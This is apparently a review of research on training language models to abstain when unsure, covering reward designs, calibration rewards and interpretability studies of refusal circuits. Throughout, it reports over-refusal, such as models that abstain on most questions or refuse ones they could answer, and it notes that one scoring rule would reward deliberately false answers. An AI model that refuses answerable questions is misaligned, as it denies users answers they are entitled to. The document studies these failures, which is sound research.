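| Version | Llama: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
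| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Gao and colleagues stress that KARL gave more right answers than the prompted model. But because it abstained on some questions, Llama's share of right answers was nearly 14 points lower with KARL than with a right-or-wrong reward. KARL still clearly beat random abstention, which would have left the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward with 33.4% right answers.

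KARL gave more right answers than TruthRL's reward but also more wrong ones, so it is less clear whether it sorts questions better. Its design explains part of both increases. The two rewards produce different advantages only when a group contains a right answer, and KARL then always discourages abstaining. In a group of eight responses where the other seven all attempt an answer, abstaining scores better on average under KARL only if the chance of being right is below about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's reward.

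The two-bell-curve calculation can remove the effect of the cut-off if the version with a right-or-wrong reward stands in for what each model would have answered. It gives these distances between right and wrong questions, in standard deviations:

| Test | Llama: TruthRL's reward | Llama: KARL | Qwen: TruthRL's reward | Qwen: KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
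| TriviaQA | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

On the two trivia sets, the methods are about equally good at separating questions the model can answer from those it can't, so KARL's advantage there comes mainly from a less cautious cut-off. KARL separated them better on ARC-Challenge for both models and on BioASQ for Llama, but worse on BioASQ for Qwen. Avoiding total collapse is still a benefit, because a collapsed model answers no questions.

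### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Another approach leaves the decision to abstain out of training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². At p = 0.7, an honest 0.7 earns 0.49, while claiming certainty earns 0.40 and claiming 0.5 earns 0.45. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

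Some scoring rules lack that second property. If the penalty is logarithmic instead of squared, an honest answer with p = 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, so the model would do better by giving answers it knows to be false.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions and accompanying passages, after removing none, one or both of the passages relevant to each question. They then tested it on those questions and on six other sets.

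| Version | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| The same, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
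| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so this is direct evidence that the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy barely fell. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence carried no information about whether it was right. On HotpotQA, though, that model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the calibration reward. There the calibration reward seems to have taught the model to report a signal it already had. On the other datasets, the stated confidence learned with the calibration reward did better than any of the alternatives.

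Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than the reward. That instruction alone reduced the ordinary version's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. HotpotQA with missing passages also makes learning easier, because absent evidence is easier for the model to detect than a gap in its own memory.

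### Keeping the model trying

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to the training objective. The reward is 1 for a right answer, r for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above r. In a small maze task where the agent could reach a goal or retreat to a safe square, ordinary training with r = 0.1 eliminated retreating, and every tested value from 0.3 up made the agent always retreat. This happens because the gradient of the average reward shrinks as one outcome approaches certainty. A model that abstains 99.9% of the time gets almost no signal to try again, even on questions it could learn to answer.

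Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each question:

(1 − r) log P(right) + r log(1 − P(wrong))

As P(right) approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to find right answers doesn't fade.

Suppose the model attempts a question a fraction a of the time, and each attempt has a fixed chance p of being right. If p is at least r, the expression is still highest when the model always answers. If p is lower, the expression is highest at a = (1 − r)/(1 − p), which makes the chance of a wrong answer exactly 1 − r. With r = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the model should attempt the question 40% of the time, and it will be wrong 20% of the time overall. The threshold is still r, but below it the model keeps making some attempts, so training can detect any improvement.

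Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using five values of r, each with a matching instruction in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME competition problems, raising r from 0 to 0.8 cut the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and its right answers by 3.1 percentage points. If the model attempted every problem at r = 0, its right answers fell from 20.9% to 17.8%, whereas attempting the same reduced number of problems at random would have left about 5.6% right. No other result in these studies shows so much selectivity with so small a loss of right answers.

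The GracefulRL paper also trains the same models with the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues, then makes them abstain when their confidence falls below a cut-off, which it varies. GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones across the whole range, so its advantage isn't just the result of a different cut-off. The comparison doesn't show whether GracefulRL made the models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones or better at mathematics.

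Mathematics may be unusually suited to this training because a failed attempt at a problem can show up in the model's reasoning, whereas a wrongly recalled date comes with no such sign of error. In its reasoning, the trained model often mentions a contradiction or a technique it can't recall just before it abstains.

In Minesweeper, where retreating means playing safe moves without finishing the board, a fallback reward even increased wins. With a fallback reward of r = 0.5, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 77.4% of boards and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained only to win. A model given ordinary training with the same r always played safe, so it never won or lost.

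The mathematics model also abstained on *AbstentionBench*'s questions from other fields. Its F1 score for abstaining was 0.472 with the instruction for r = 0.2 and 0.677 with the instruction for r = 0.8, while an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. The trained model had the same weights at both settings, so it scored below or above the ordinary model depending on the wording of the prompt.

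## Whether learned refusals track knowledge on new questions

If training teaches a model to consult its own knowledge, the model should still be more likely to refuse questions it would get wrong than ones it would get right when the topic, wording or setting changes. The total number of refusals may reasonably change, since a prompt can ask for more or less caution. In tests so far, refusals often stay selective on questions similar to those in training but become much less so when the prompt changes or irrelevant documents appear. Experiments on models' internal activity suggest one reason is that the decision to refuse depends partly on whether a subject is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about it.

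### Changing the prompt

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. On short questions, a right answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so refusing had a higher expected score than answering only when the model had less than a 10% chance of being right. The training questions included trivia and mathematics, and a quarter of the mathematics problems had no answer.

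The refusals carried over to SimpleQA, which was not among the training sets. In one version, MiMo's wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 12.4% while its right answers stayed at 1.9%. If it had refused the same number of questions at random, its right answers would have fallen to about 0.5%. Qwen's right answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%, compared with 0.2% under random refusal. Qwen also declined about 30% of requests for biographies, although the explicit reward for refusing applied only to short questions.

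In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added to half of the training prompts an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested the trained model without the instruction, its correct refusals of unanswerable questions fell to zero. This is a more extreme version of the effect in *ConfQA*, where the trained model fabricated far more often without its cautious prompt.

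The result is surprising because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. Perhaps the model almost never refused without it. Training would then have had almost no refusals to reward in that half of the data, and the model would have learned to refuse only when told to. Counting refusals in each half during training would test this. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, which is practical, but the model would still depend on that instruction.

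*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single unanswerable problem, with 32 sampled responses at each of ten steps, is enough to change when a model abstains. Since one problem can't teach a model which facts it knows, the training more plausibly changes how readily the model uses an ability it already has. That is closer to moving the threshold for abstaining than to improving how well the model separates questions it can answer from those it can't. However, the questions in this study, like those in the experiment with the missing instruction, are ones nobody could answer.

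### Changing the topic

Abstention often carries over poorly to new subjects. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on questions about time and tested them on other kinds of question. Both models made more correct abstentions on those other questions after supervised fine-tuning on the easier time questions, but only the larger model did after fine-tuning on the harder ones. These gains may come only from abstaining more often. Reinforcement learning made the models overconfident.

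Liang and colleagues found better transfer with the 3-billion-parameter model they had trained to spot defective questions. It also abstained more on the unanswerable questions in PopQA, a set about obscure subjects, with little effect on its accuracy on answerable ones. On questions of world knowledge, correct refusals rose sharply, needless refusals rose modestly, and accuracy fell slightly. Liang and colleagues attribute these changes to a stricter threshold, which is plausible because the original model rarely abstained on these questions.

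These mixed results are consistent with R-Tuning's uneven scores on unfamiliar subjects and with refusal-tuned Llama 3, which did no better than random refusal on Natural Questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning generalises poorly across subjects and models, and that further fine-tuning can weaken it.

### Adding retrieved documents

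Many chatbots search for documents before they answer. When these don't help, a model that consults its own knowledge should fall back on what it remembers. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tested this with Qwen2.5 7B. It sorted questions into the four categories of Gekhman and colleagues and counted HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions as known.

The researchers compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which adds documents to the training questions. In the version shown here, all the training documents were irrelevant. The model learned to answer correctly if it knew the fact and to refuse if it didn't. The last column is calculated from the published rates. "Known" always means that the model could answer without documents.

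| Documents | Version | Right | Wrong | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 40% | 57% | 0% | 5% |
| | R-Tuning | 32% | 49% | 11% | 28% |
| | In-context fine-tuning | 40% | 49% | 4% | 17% |
| Ten irrelevant | Original | 11% | 53% | 36% | 37% |
| | R-Tuning | 8% | 20% | 68% | 76% |
| | In-context fine-tuning | 33% | 24% | 27% | 58% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Original | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
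| | R-Tuning | 79% | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| | In-context fine-tuning | 64% | 13% | 17% | 29% |

Irrelevant documents made the original model refuse more than a third of the questions it knew, and it refused unknown questions no more often than known ones. R-Tuning made this over-refusal worse. By the two-bell-curve calculation, R-Tuning separated known from unknown questions by 0.7 standard deviations without documents, as in its training, but by only 0.2 with irrelevant ones. In-context fine-tuning separated them by about 0.8 in both settings.

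R-Tuning's refusals were of some use when the model was given irrelevant documents, since 29% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 17% for the original model. The refusals may have tracked which questions the documents had confused the model about, but they had little to do with what it could have answered from memory.

In-context fine-tuning used only irrelevant documents, and the resulting model refused many questions even when the prompt contained the answer. When one document contained the answer, right answers fell from the original model's 86% to 64%, while wrong answers fell by only about one percentage point.

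Models that refused better were not always better calibrated either. The researchers also trained versions on documents that included the answer. These versions never refused in any of the three settings, but their confidence had the best (lowest) Brier scores. With irrelevant documents, the best of them scored 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the version in the table, 0.33 for the original model and 0.41 for R-Tuning. A model's confidence can therefore be informative even if the model never refuses.

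The researchers used that uncertainty to decide when the model should refuse. With a simple cut-off on uncertainty, the in-context version in the table refused 46% of known questions when all the documents were irrelevant. Adding a first step that checked the model's uncertainty without documents lowered over-refusal to 18% and raised the share of responses that were either right or proper refusals from 67% to 73%. The researchers tested this method on its own in the idealised case where every document was irrelevant, with cut-offs tuned on separate questions.

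The two Trust-Align models in *DeclineCraft* refused nearly at random, which fits this pattern. On the questions they still attempted, they were about as accurate as the models they started from (52.2% against 50.3% for the 3B version, and 57.4% against 60.5% for the 7B version).

### Familiar names and the default to decline

Studies of a model's internal activity can help explain these failures. A probe shows that the activity contains some information, but this is only a correlation, and the model may not use it. To get causal evidence, researchers change the activity and observe whether the response changes.

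*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) broke the activity of the base Gemma 2 2B model into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept. Some features responded to names the model recognised and others to unfamiliar names. The researchers then changed the strength of these features in the chat version. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the chat model refuse almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening a known-name feature could make it fabricate answers, though on average this reduced refusals only slightly. These results are causal evidence that features that track familiarity, learned in pretraining, can control refusals after fine-tuning.

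In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced how these features affected each other and the response.

1. Any user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default, which Anthropic calls a counter-intuitive result.
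2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen this default. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the strength of features inside Claude. When they strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features for the question about Jordan, its responses sometimes suggested uncertainty.

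The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude refuse. Claude declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study.

Such refusals track the model's knowledge better than random ones would, since models know less about obscure people, but they depend more on the person than on the specific fact being asked about. A model that works this way would be most likely to fabricate when asked for obscure details about famous people, and to refuse unnecessarily when it knows the answer to a question about an obscure person.

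The evidence is causal but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to use interventions much stronger than these features' normal activity. Even then, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their examples come from those successes.

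### Errors that look like knowledge

If familiarity controls refusals, it should be hard to train a model to refuse the questions it gets wrong about familiar people. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked each model 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth.

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, because the error relied on something the model had learned about the person. For example, the model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. They called the remaining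 errors unassociated.

Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated errors made up 16% of all its errors, but about 29% of its errors about the people with the most Wikipedia page views. They may therefore matter more in ordinary use than in tests full of obscure names.

Probes on Llama's internal activity separated unassociated errors from right answers well, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, about chance, for associated errors.

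Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered with unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those it had originally answered with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. By the two-bell-curve calculation, the unassociated errors were about 1.5 standard deviations from the right answers, while the associated errors were not separated from them. The model's refusals were therefore well chosen for unassociated errors but effectively random for associated ones, a difference that a single refusal rate for all errors would hide.

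Training on the associated errors instead hardly helped. The model refused only 33% of new questions with associated errors and 23.5% of those with unassociated errors.

Part of the internal similarity between associated errors and right answers follows from the definition, because Cheang and colleagues identified associated errors by their reliance on attention to the name. But disrupting the model's representation of the name, or of the final token, also affected both groups in similar ways, which the definition did not guarantee. These interventions are causal evidence about how the answers arise. It is less certain that the similarity explains the failed refusals. The fine-tuning used small added matrices, 1,000 refusal examples and one pass through the data, so more extensive training might do better.

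*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports more favourable results. It finds that, before a model answers, its internal activity differs between facts it will recall correctly and facts it will get wrong, and that this difference survives changes to the context. It also examines individual facts, not just familiar and unfamiliar names. However, its probes provide only correlational evidence, as did the classifiers that revealed hidden knowledge.

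The two findings may not conflict. In the experiments by Cheang and colleagues, most of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a probe could do well on a mixed set of errors while missing most of the associated ones.

### Components that answer and components that abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

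For each question, they compared the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an ordinary answer with its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The margin is the first score minus the second, so a positive margin favors answering. The sign of the margin predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favored answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models therefore had useful information about which questions were answerable, but often answered the unanswerable ones anyway.

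To find which components were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to widen the difference between the two kinds of question. They then added pressure to open or close every gate. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates withstood this pressure, a median of 5.2% of the model. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, so the push to abstain often came too late or was too weak.

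Strengthening each group gave these averages across the ten models. The last column applies the two-bell-curve calculation.

| Change | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Stronger abstaining components | 80.3% | 41.5% | 1.1 |
| Stronger answering components | 58.2% | 21.0% | 1.0 |

Both changes altered how often the models refused but had almost no effect on how well they chose which questions to answer. This is causal evidence that models have internal controls that act much like a cut-off. Removing components supports that interpretation. Without the abstaining components, the models often switched from abstaining to answering on borderline questions, but the AUROC fell by only 0.03. Removing the answering components lowered it by 0.17, so the information about which questions are answerable seems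 to lie mainly in those components.

The models also did not use all of this information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. It raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 and cut refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also made better decisions than the original margin on two new datasets, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Part of the gain in correct decisions comes from a better cut-off, but AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so the models' own decisions must leave out some useful information.

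Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows a wider gap between the information it holds and when it refuses. A linear probe at layer 15 separates answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy. But in the same test the model declined only 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were no better than random. The probe result is correlational and may partly reflect style, because the two kinds of question came from different sources. A small language model labelled the refusals and may have mislabelled some.

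This test, like the work of Nguyen and colleagues, concerns questions that nobody could answer. A model could improve its refusals on such questions by gaining better access to information already in its activity, without learning anything new.

### What CRaFT changes inside a model

Son and colleagues compared models before and after a full refusal-tuning method, which none of these internal studies did. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with CRaFT, then on safety refusals, and compared each with the original model on the matched prompts described earlier.

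A probe separated prompts about fictional or unsupported things from their answerable versions with 95–96% accuracy before training and about 96% afterwards. The overlap between knowledge refusals and safety refusals also remained large. This correlational evidence suggests that training mostly changed how the models used an existing distinction. But the prompts were all clear cases, which left the probe little room to improve.

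Son and colleagues also tested whether the shared refusal signal causes refusals by adding it to the models' activity on prompts that the models normally answered. Refusals rose sharply in Llama, moderately in Qwen and slightly in Gemma. The part of the signal specific to missing knowledge appeared mainly in the final layers, and adding it in one example made the refusal sound more like an expression of uncertainty than the application of a safety rule. They conclude that the refusal forms first and the reason for it forms later. If so, training that strengthens the shared first step will mainly make the model refuse more, whatever the reason.

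The result is more favourable on Natural Questions, which CRaFT's original recipe leaves out of training. The last column shows how many right answers would remain if the original model dropped answers at random.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Right under random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 26.5% | 42.1% | – |
| | CRaFT | 18.3% | 21.0% | 15.2% |
| | CRaFT, then safety training | 24.0% | 34.7% | 22.7% |
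| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 13.1% | 52.1% | – |
| | CRaFT | 15.6% | 30.3% | 9.2% |
| | CRaFT, then safety training | 16.3% | 29.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 26.3% | 33.9% | – |
| | CRaFT | 20.3% | 24.4% | 19.5% |
| | CRaFT, then safety training | 25.4% | 15.2% | 17.8% |

CRaFT beat random refusal clearly for Qwen, by a smaller margin for Llama, and barely for Gemma. The safety training then more than halved Gemma's original share of wrong answers while keeping almost all of its right ones. A stricter cut-off can't easily explain this improvement, but it is also a strange result for training on harmful requests, and neither Llama nor Qwen showed anything comparable.

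Some of these gains may come from changed answers rather than better refusals. Qwen gave more right answers after CRaFT than before, and refusals alone cannot increase that number.
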